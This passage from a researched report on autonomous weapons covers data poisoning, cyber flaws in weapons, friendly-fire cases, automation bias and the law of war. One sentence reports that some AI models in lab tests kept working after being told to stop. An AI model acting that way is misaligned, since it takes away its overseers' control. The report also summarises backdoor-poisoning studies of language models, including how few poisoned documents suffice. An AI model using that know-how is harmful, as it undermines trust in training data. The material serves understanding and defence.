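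Researchers have shown this repeatedly with vision models. In a 2017 experiment called BadNets, a New York University team trained a network to read road signs correctly unless they had a certain sticker. When the team put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign. In the same year, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, put a backdoor into a face-recognition model by adding about 50 false images to a training set of some 600,000. The trigger worked more than 90% of the time. Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis found in 2021 that 300 poisoned images among 3 million were enough to put a backdoor into a model that learns from images and their captions.

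*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes attacks on language models with between 600 million and 13 billion adjustable settings, each trained from scratch. Putting 250 poisoned documents in the training text was enough to reliably make models of every size produce gibberish in response to a trigger, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, so adding clean text did not weaken the attack.

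By contrast, an older experiment found that larger models needed a higher poisoning rate. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), a rate of 3% was enough for a model with 7 billion settings, but models with 13 and 30 billion needed at least 5% and 10%. The study gave existing models extra training on a small dataset and used a trigger with several parts, which may explain why its result differs. The attack also required examples that taught the models to ignore incomplete triggers. Without them, a backdoor may activate by accident, making testers more likely to notice it.

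Nobody has shown that 250 images would be enough to poison a weapon's vision model, though the vision experiments suggest that the number could be small. Making a model produce gibberish is also simpler than making it mistake one vehicle for another. A model is much harder to poison if the army photographs and labels all its own training images than if it starts from a public model, as many developers do. But even an army that makes its own images may use footage from the front, where the enemy controls some of what the cameras film. If its staff label convincing decoys as real launchers, the enemy has put false examples into the training set without needing access to the army's computers.

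### What audits of real weapons have found

Between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers found serious cyber flaws in nearly every major weapon they tested during development, according to GAO. One two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. A third took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens and manipulate the system.

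The testers mostly used simple methods. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up online. In one system, an ordinary user could read an administrator's password because internal messages were unencrypted. An earlier assessment had found 20 flaws in another weapon, but its developers had fixed only one.

Operators often failed to notice the intrusions. One team worked undetected for several weeks. When another team rebooted a system, the system's operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. A third system's alarm correctly indicated an intrusion, but it was useless because it was always red.

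GAO did not name the weapons or identify any of them as autonomous, and developers may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service. But the tests probably missed many other flaws. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, whereas a real enemy could spend years. None of the tests covered counterfeit parts.

Progress since then has been uneven. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that weapons programmes were running more cyber tests, but three of the five it examined had awarded contracts without any cybersecurity requirements. The Navy agreed to write guidance on including these requirements in contracts, and as of May 2026 expected to finish it by the end of the 2028 financial year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that two programmes to modernise the B-52 bomber each plan to run two key cyber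 tests only after production begins, when flaws are harder to fix.

The latest results from the Pentagon's test office are somewhat better, but they cover too few systems to establish a trend. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates six of 12 systems, or half, as survivable (able to withstand the threats they would face in combat), compared with 30% over the previous nine years. If the true rate were still 30%, there would be about a 12% chance of six or more out of 12 passing. Four systems were not survivable and two were only partly so, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Some networks were also off-limits to the testers.

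Oversight may be weakening. In June 2026, GAO found that staff cuts since May 2025 limit how broadly and deeply the test office can examine weapons (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). Commanders also may not make full use of the findings. Pentagon official David McKeown doubted that they understood what a weapon's cyber flaws would mean for their missions (Breaking Defense, 2025).

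### Whether an intruder has ever aimed a weapon

No public record appears to describe an intruder making a weapon fire at a target the intruder chose. Vignard describes a hypothetical scenario in which a hacked autonomous weapon attacks civilians or its own side.

The most often cited case is Iran's capture of a US drone in 2011. On 4 December Iranian media announced that the armed forces had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy surveillance drone. Early reports said Iran had shot it down, and later ones credited an electronic-warfare unit. On 8 December state television showed the drone almost intact, with its underside hidden. The United States confirmed the loss and asked for the drone back, but US officials blamed a malfunction.

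The drone's good condition fits the Iranian engineer's disputed story of jamming and spoofing, but it also fits a fault after which the drone glided down or landed by itself. Even if the engineer was right, Iran deceived the drone's navigation from outside without altering its software. The RQ-170 was also unarmed, so the case would show that an enemy can capture a drone without showing that an enemy can choose what a weapon attacks.

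A second, even weaker claim comes from the German magazine *Behörden Spiegel*, which reported in July 2015 that a German Patriot battery in Turkey had carried out "unexplained" commands after a possible hack. Germany's defence ministry said it had no evidence of this, and the battery did not fire.

The lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring, because armed forces rarely publicise such incidents and investigators may struggle to tell an intrusion from a malfunction. Intruders have also had few chances, since autonomous weapons have been rare.

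### The trade-off between hijacking and recall

Disabling a weapon is much easier than aiming it. An intruder can disable a drone by corrupting almost any essential file. To aim it at a particular building, the intruder must know how the software works and make a change that the crew's checks don't catch, and the drone must fly close enough to the building. If the intruder had a 50% chance of getting in and a 50% chance of completing each of those three steps, the attack would succeed only about 6% of the time.

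An intruder can cause an unintended attack without choosing a target. Deleting the weapon's no-strike list takes little more skill than corrupting a file, and the weapon may then hit a hospital. This suits an enemy who wants to discredit the weapon's user and doesn't care which civilians die.

Removing a weapon's radio stops an enemy from hijacking it over that link, but it also stops its users from calling it back, as with the silent Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia. Vignard asks what an army would do if it discovered a security flaw in a weapon already circling out of contact, since it could neither repair the software nor recall the weapon. A long flight may also give an enemy more time to find and exploit a flaw.

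A sensible compromise is a receiver that accepts only an order to stop or return. An intruder who took over this link could call off the attack but not give the weapon a new target. That would give the enemy's tanks some protection, but civilians would be no worse off than if the weapon had failed to launch. Armed forces may dislike this design because an enemy with a stolen key could stop a whole attack.

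Weapons that run the same software share its flaws, whether or not they have a communications link. In February 2022, an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, intruders entered the management network of the satellite company Viasat and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems across Europe, including some in Ukraine. A drone fleet with identical software could have the same weakness, and Scharre lists hacking among the possible causes of such a mass failure. Using several different programs would limit the spread, but Vignard points out that different systems are harder to test together and may interact in unexpected ways.

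### What changes when AI finds the flaws

Finding a software flaw used to take a skilled person weeks or months. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which machines had to find and repair flaws within seconds, and the Pentagon later hired the winning team to search military software. In DARPA's next such contest, which ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers planted in real software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

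AI models remove some of the protection that older weapons got from obscurity. Few people outside the manufacturer had a reason to spend months studying a missile's code, but an AI model can do it cheaply if an enemy obtains a copy. Copies are easy to get from cheap drones, since some crash without exploding. After Ukrainian specialists extracted the Molniya drone's unencrypted code, they could have searched it for flaws as well as for its list of targets.

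Defenders have a clear advantage in being able to search the original source code before the weapon enters service, but they can take a long time to install a repair. One programme told GAO that it was supposed to install software fixes within 21 days, though fully testing a fix could take months. Some deployed weapons can receive fixes only when they return to certain places. Suppose both sides find the same flaw on the same day, the enemy needs a week to exploit it and the army needs 90 days to test and install a repair. The weapon is then exposed for 83 days. Finding flaws faster does not by itself shorten that period, so AI will probably help attackers more than defenders when weapons are already in service and slow to update. For new weapons, AI could easily help defenders more.

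### How well the defences work

To protect updates, the developer digitally signs each one with a private key, and the weapon checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key cannot create signatures, so an enemy who captures the weapon cannot use that key to sign false updates. The weapon must also reject old versions, because their signatures remain valid even after flaws in them become known.

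A digital signature does not protect software if an intruder steals the developer's private key or alters the code before the developer signs it. The Stuxnet worm included components signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. In 2020 intruders altered the software of SolarWinds, a US company, while it was being built. SolarWinds then signed the altered software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, recommends cyber assessments of supply chains and of software factories, the systems on which developers build and release code.

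The weapon also needs to check who sent each command, because encryption keeps an enemy from reading a command but doesn't show who sent it. The sender can use a secret key to calculate a short code from the command. The weapon repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ. With a 64-bit code, a random guess has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of being right. Each command should also contain a number that never repeats, so that the weapon can reject a genuine command that an enemy has recorded and sent again.

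The secret key has to be inside the weapon, which an enemy may capture. Tamper-resistant chips make keys hard to extract, and some erase them when someone opens the case. These chips add cost, which matters for a drone that flies once. Giving every drone its own key is cheaper and keeps one captured drone from exposing the rest.

None of these measures would detect a poisoned training set, since the army would be signing and encrypting a model that was already faulty. Developers can record where every image came from and have separate teams check the labels. They can also train two classifiers on images from different sources and allow an attack only if both agree, so a backdoor in one would not be enough to cause an attack.

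A separate safety circuit limits the damage when everything else has failed. According to GAO, two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet in 2015 by entering through a connected component and reaching the internal network that controls the car's main functions. A weapon is safer if the circuit that arms its warhead has no such connection to the main computer. Many munitions already have fuzes that stay safe until they detect two independent physical signs of launch, such as acceleration and spin. Designers could add a timer that permanently disarms the warhead after 20 minutes and that no radio message or software update can change. The circuit could not distinguish an ambulance from a missile launcher, but it would disarm the warhead after 20 minutes even if an intruder had rewritten all of the drone's software.

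## Why supervisors and stop orders may fail

Armed forces often rely on a supervisor who can order a weapon to stop, rather than on an automatic safeguard such as a timer that disarms the warhead. The supervisor has to notice the mistake, decide to act and send the order. The weapon then has to receive the order and stop before it hits anything. In most of the accidents described below, people saw no reason to stop until it was too late, because they trusted the machine or their own mistaken understanding of events.

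### Orders that arrive late or not at all

Jamming, hills and tall buildings can all block a stop order, and a drone without a receiver, like the Molniya at Zaporizhzhia, cannot get one. A weapon that loses contact follows a rule its designers chose. It might fly home, circle until the link returns or carry on with the attack. Armed forces that buy autonomous weapons to defeat jamming have an obvious reason to choose the last option, but then the weapon keeps attacking when nobody can stop it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 forbids a semi-autonomous drone that loses its link from selecting new targets by itself. For autonomous weapons, it relies instead on its limits on time and area.

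A stop order takes time even over a working link. Suppose a drone mistakes a bus 1 km away for a troop carrier and flies towards it at 100 km/h, so it will arrive in 36 seconds. The video reaches the supervisor 2 seconds late. The supervisor needs 15 seconds to recognise the bus and 5 seconds to send the order, which takes another second to arrive. The order therefore reaches the drone after 23 seconds, with 13 seconds to spare. If the drone had first detected the bus at 300 m, it would have hit it after 11 seconds.

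Working out what has gone wrong can take much longer than sending an order. Scharre cites the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open, partly because its indicator light had failed too. A supervisor who is looking elsewhere also has to catch up with events before doing anything useful. Scharre compares this to handing a distracted driver the wheel of a self-driving car in fast, dense traffic, which gives "merely the illusion of control".

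Even a stop order that arrives in time can conflict with the software's earlier instructions. Designers might program a drone to ignore radio commands whenever it detects jamming, because an enemy could be sending false ones. The drone would then also ignore a genuine stop order sent through the jamming. Or they might program it to complete any dive it has begun, so that a live warhead does not fall at random. Both rules are reasonable, but someone has to decide before launch whether a stop order overrides them. In laboratory tests, some AI models have continued a task after being explicitly instructed to stop, though there is no public record of a weapon in service doing so.

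### How much damage a delay allows

Scharre uses the term damage potential for the harm a failing weapon could do before someone corrects it. This harm depends on how dangerous the weapon and its task are, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. He adds that armed forces should consider all the weapons of one type together, because they share faults.

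A simple formula built from these variables illustrates how they interact. (Scharre does not give one.)

wrong attacks = N × q × min(M, r × t)

Here N is the number of weapons with the fault, q is the share of their attacks that hit the wrong thing, M is the number of shots each weapon carries, r is the number of shots it fires per minute, and t is the delay in minutes before a stop order takes effect. The term min(M, r × t) is the smaller of M and r × t, since a weapon stops firing when the order takes effect or when it runs out of ammunition.

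Suppose 100 weapons each carry 8 shots and fire 6 a minute, and half of their attacks go wrong. If the stop order takes 2 minutes, each weapon has time to fire 12 shots but carries only 8, so the total is 100 × 0.5 × 8 = 400 wrong attacks.

| Delay before weapons stop | Shots per weapon | Wrong attacks by 100 weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 50 |
| 30 seconds | 3 | 150 |
| 1 minute | 6 | 300 |
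| 80 seconds or more | 8 | 400 |

In this example, a stop order that takes more than 80 seconds achieves nothing, because the weapons are already empty. Cutting the delay from 2 minutes to 90 seconds would therefore not prevent any wrong attacks. Making each weapon pause after two shots until a person renews its permission would help more. That would limit the total to 100, however slow the supervisor was, but a weapon that had lost its link would be useless after its second shot.

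The formula counts attacks, not victims, and assumes every weapon has the fault and finds enough things to shoot at. If only one of the 100 weapons were faulty, the total would be 4 attacks.

Scharre compares several weapons that could use the same sensor to attack radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator already has in mind, so it has little opportunity to find a wrong one. A Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has many more chances to find a wrong target, but it can attack only once because the attack destroys it. After a mistake, its users can stop launching Harpies, though they may be unable to recall those already flying. A reusable drone with several missiles could make a series of wrong attacks in one flight. A person who had to approve each attack could stop the drone after the first mistake, provided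 they recognised it as one.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of supervision involve the US Patriot air-defence system. In one mode, the crew must approve each launch, and in another, called auto-fire, the system launches by itself once the crew has made it ready. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery crew's screen showed the supposed missile coming straight at them. According to the summary of the British inquiry in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), they had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

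The misclassification resulted from a badly drawn target profile. The Patriot's criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The British inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have caught the error, but it failed at both ends. The battery's encrypted query got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's IFF had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, although an aircraft without power for its IFF might not have answered that query either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring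 battery and had a poor view of other air traffic. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, but it means that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that it fired by itself.)

The battery had a human in the loop, and the crew approved the launch. The Ministry of Defence reports that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US military's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules.

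After the Tornado's loss, Patriot batteries stayed on standby to prevent automatic launches. On 2 April one of them shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. In Scharre's account, the software showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to "ready" to prepare for an attack. The battery was in auto-fire mode, so this amounted to an order to fire, but the operator either did not know that or had forgotten it. A Patriot missile launched and hit the F/A-18, for reasons investigators could not explain.

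*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of how people worked with the system, gives a simpler version in which the software misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. Scharre's version is more detailed and draws partly on correspondence with Hawley. If Scharre's version is right, the operator still controlled the launch but misunderstood what the control did.

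Patriots fired in 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18% of engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriots therefore shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. As with the drone searching a town, a very low error rate caused a large share of engagements to be mistakes because real targets were so rare. The automation also had benefits that any fix would need to preserve, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

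The panel found that encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and its members remained puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The panel also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving the crew more control.

More control alone would not have been enough, because the Tornado's crew died after a person approved the launch. Hawley traces the problem back many years. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army neither fully fixed this nor taught its operators about it. The Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". Crews trained largely by repeating set drills, and units tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's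 *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything in the air.

Hawley attributes the crews' behaviour to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but warns against blaming them too much. They largely did what the Army had trained them to do.

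### Other air-defence accidents

Too little trust in a machine's data can also be deadly. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, say that the crew rejected the Aegis combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The Navy's investigation supports the narrower claim that Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. In either version, the crew would have done better to check their beliefs against the machine's data.

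In October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired unexpectedly at an army training ground at Lohatla, South Africa, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. This is the accident that comes closest to a weapon running out of control. Early press reports suggested a computer fault, but the defence ministry later blamed a mechanical failure. The cause remains disputed, and nobody has shown that the gun's software selected the soldiers as a target. The accident is better evidence of how many rounds a gun can fire before someone stops it. A twin-barrelled gun of this type can fire about 1,100 rounds a minute, or roughly 90 in the five seconds someone might need to reach a switch.

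The most detailed recent evidence comes from the early hours of 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the fighters for anti-ship missiles like those Yemen's Houthi movement was launching. One missile destroyed a fighter, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second fighter, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

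Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group's watch captain took almost five minutes to order a halt after a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". The investigation found that people had also ignored or failed to hear calls to cease fire. In five minutes, a weapon firing six shots a minute could fire 30 times, nearly four times as many shots as the weapons in the earlier example carry.

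The people on watch did not know the ship's IFF was not working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also failed repeatedly, including for about three hours that evening. In the previous 45 days, the cruiser had spent only seven operating with the strike group. The Navy found the captain's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information available, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

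The Navy later discovered that the software problem affecting IFF also affected other ships, including some that were not cruisers. It told The War Zone that it had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting flaws in Aegis. Only the Gettysburg fired on its own side, but the spread of the problem supports Scharre's point about counting every weapon that shares a fault.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

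Accident reports can't establish how common automation bias is, because investigators rarely study the occasions when a crew correctly overruled a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it in about 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a set of visual features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

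In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations, and were more likely to do so if the adviser had been thoroughly tested. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with more, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

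The curve doesn't measure automation bias directly. Much of the advice was correct, so some of the people who changed their answers were using the AI well. Participants also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to a well-tested AI.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test in 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the original sample. This time they looked at wrong advice from the AI in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that cadets changed their answer to match the wrong advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%. Without adjustment, cadets switched to match wrong advice in 3.9% of all the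 easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, and the comparison group in 9.0%.

The result suggests that military training may reduce automation bias, but doesn't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the public, and knew more about AI. They also sat at a screen with nothing at stake, unlike the Patriot crew who thought a missile was coming at them.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of trials suggests that they included trials in which the first answer already agreed with the AI. A person who was right at first would then count as rejecting correct advice.

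The experiment's main limitation as evidence about autonomous weapons is that it tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they fail to act when a machine gives no warning. Failing to act matters more for a supervisor on the loop, because the weapon attacks unless the supervisor intervenes.

Better software can make it harder for supervisors to catch mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a weapon is wrong once in 1,000 attacks, a supervisor may check hundreds of correct attacks before the first mistake and come to believe that checking is a waste of time. Trainers could insert false alarms into exercises to keep supervisors alert. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board recommended similar training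 for Patriot crews, with confusing scenarios that included surprises.

### Whether machines could make fewer mistakes

People also shoot the wrong target even when no automation misleads them. On 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es. All six crew members ejected safely, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 rather than a ground-based missile battery. One pilot fired three missiles at the three jets, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*. If so, a person made the same mistake three times before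 anyone stopped the attack. No final investigation appears to be public, and it is unclear whether the F-15s' IFF was on.

A US F-16 pilot had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary US assessment quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The pilot survived. The assessment does not mention automation.

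Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that machines could eventually cause fewer civilian casualties than people do. A robot does not have to protect its own life, so it can wait to shoot until it is more certain. It does not shoot out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, and it may be able to combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin does not claim that existing weapons do better than people, but he argues that banning autonomous weapons now could prevent the development of ones that would save lives.

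The strongest part of this case is that an unmanned battery could risk waiting to fire more easily than a crewed one. The Tornado's crew would probably have lived if the Patriot crew had held fire a little longer. But a machine holds fire only if its designers program it to. Armed forces may program an expensive weapon to protect itself, or may decide that missing an enemy is worse than hitting a bystander.

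Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger officer, draws the opposite conclusion from a human mistake. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a long battle in Afghanistan in 2009. Snipers and a machine-gun team reported enemy movement, and intercepted radio messages seemed to confirm it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and their fire wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but a person should still decide in close ground combat, where judging someone's intentions depends on context. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are fewer sources of confusion.

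That distinction is sensible, though the Patriot and Vincennes cases show that the air is not always a simple environment. The anecdote supports Arkin as much as Ramos, since an experienced officer with good information still got it wrong. Neither has data directly comparing people and autonomous weapons on the same task in the same conditions, and no such data appear to be public.

Even if machines made fewer mistakes on average than people, their mistakes might be more dangerous because many could happen at once. Suppose 100 human crews each have a 2% chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day, independently of one another. They make two mistakes a day on average and almost never make ten. Now suppose 100 identical machines work perfectly on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day a shared fault makes each of them attack the wrong target once. They average half as many mistakes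 as the crews, but all 100 come on the same day, perhaps before anyone can withdraw the machines. An army that fears a massacre or an accidental war might reasonably prefer the crews, even though they make more mistakes on average.

A person and a machine together can do better than either alone, but only if the person carefully checks the machine's proposals. If a machine proposes a wrong target 2% of the time and an alert supervisor catches 80% of those errors, the rate of wrong attacks falls to 0.4%. With a tired or overly trusting supervisor who catches only 10%, it falls only to 1.8%.

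### From approving attacks to monitoring them

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how US forces choose targets. The document is unclassified but not public. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it describes a current practice in which a human in the loop initiates actions, and an expected move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future warfare and enemies' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

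The passage comes from a chapter on the future, so it does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. It keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may be accurate now, but it is hard to reconcile with the future the doctrine describes.

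When supervisors monitor attacks instead of approving them, attacks can go ahead unchecked if the supervisor is busy. Suppose an AI system identifies 60 targets an hour and a supervisor needs two minutes to check each one. If every attack needs approval, the supervisor checks 30 and the other 30 wait. If attacks go ahead unless the supervisor objects, those 30 happen without a check. The Pentagon could avoid this by adding supervisors or limiting the system to 30 attacks an hour, but a limit would give up some of the speed that makes AI attractive.

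## Why a faulty weapon may break the law of war, and who is responsible

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), applies to autonomous weapons even though it does not mention them. Its main rules on attacks bind the people who plan, decide on or carry them out, and it requires someone to have judged each attack. A supervisor who steps in only to stop attacks may never have judged most of them.

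Those people usually pick a target and then ask whether they may attack it. But the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, or when. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the user must therefore judge, before switching the weapon on, every attack it might make. That judgement has to cover the entire search area and the time the weapon is active, including foreseeable changes. The ICRC treats each attack as beginning at activation. States have not agreed on this, but it would be awkward to say that an attack begins only when the sensors find a match, because no person would be deciding anything at that point.

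### Distinction

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank contributes to military action by its nature, whereas a bus does so only while it is being used to carry soldiers.

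A target profile describes an object's appearance, which may stay the same when its use changes. Suppose an army uses a bus to carry troops for one hour a day, and a drone with an accurate profile of that bus searches the area for an eight-hour period that includes that hour. If the drone is equally likely to find the bus at any time in its search, there is a 7 in 8 chance that it attacks the bus during civilian use, even if its sensors and software work correctly. Purpose is even harder to identify because it depends on what the enemy plans to do, and a hotel looks the same the day before troops move in.

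It can also be hard to tell from a person's actions whether the law protects them from attack. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. A thief acting for personal gain keeps that protection, while one helping the enemy loses it for as long as the theft lasts, even though the two thefts might look the same.

The law also forbids indiscriminate attacks, which strike military and civilian objects without distinction. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to send a weapon after troop carriers where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it, even if the weapon happens to hit a real troop carrier. The same weapon may therefore be lawful to use in one place but not in another. A commander might lawfully use the detector from the earlier example against an armoured column in a desert but would struggle to justify using it in a town, where most of the objects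 it flags are civilian.

### People who surrender or are wounded

The law forbids attacks on people who are surrendering, or who are defenceless because they are wounded, sick or unconscious. Software has trouble recognising these people, partly because the law sets no standard gesture for surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. A soldier's status can also change within seconds, long after the user decided to launch the weapon.

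An army that sends out a swarm of drones that cannot recognise surrender could also break the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. The ICRC says this would depend on the circumstances and manner of use. A single drone that fails to recognise one surrender would probably not break the ban, but a large swarm could be expected to strike many people who were already out of the fight.

An artillery shell cannot recognise a white flag when it lands either, and armed forces could point out that the law does not ban artillery. But a gun crew fires at a place and time that someone chose, and an observer who notices soldiers surrendering can tell the crew to stop.

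### Proportionality

An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Commanders have to estimate and compare the two without a legal formula, and both can change between launch and attack.

A designer could try to turn the proportionality requirement into a fixed rule, such as holding fire if the camera detects more than two bystanders within 50 m. For a missile launcher about to fire on a city, that rule might be stricter than the law requires. For an empty supply truck far from the front, it would allow an attack that kills two bystanders, which would very likely be excessive. Destroying the same truck may also matter a great deal before a battle and hardly at all afterwards.

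Commanders must also count indirect harm they could reasonably foresee. If a drone destroys a generator that powers both a radar and a hospital, patients may die some distance from the strike. The drone's camera would show the generator but not what it powers.

Sometimes a user may weigh several strikes as parts of one attack. The ICRC gives the example of drones that destroy radars in a coordinated attack on an air-defence system, where the value of each strike depends partly on the others. If ten drones were hunting unrelated trucks, each strike would need its own justification. A user who does not know which trucks the drones will find can justify each strike only by keeping the search area and time small.

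Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so an unexpectedly high death toll does not prove a violation. For the same reason, a reckless attack is still unlawful even if no civilians happened to be there.

### Precautions

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must warn civilians when circumstances permit. They must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

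A match with a target profile verifies only an object's appearance, which is enough to identify some warships as lawful targets, but not a bus. The duty to cancel an attack is a bigger problem, because it continues after launch and nobody can cancel a drone's attack if the drone has no receiver. The ICRC argues that choosing such a weapon can itself break the rule. The law may require the commander to use a weapon that allows a person to intervene, if doing so is feasible. A built-in safeguard such as a self-destruct timer helps, but does not by itself satisfy the duty.

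"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, which include military as well as humanitarian needs, so there is room for argument. An army facing heavy jamming could say that no recall link would have worked. The ICRC answers that a weapon nobody can stop must destroy or disable itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose.

### Legal review before a weapon enters service

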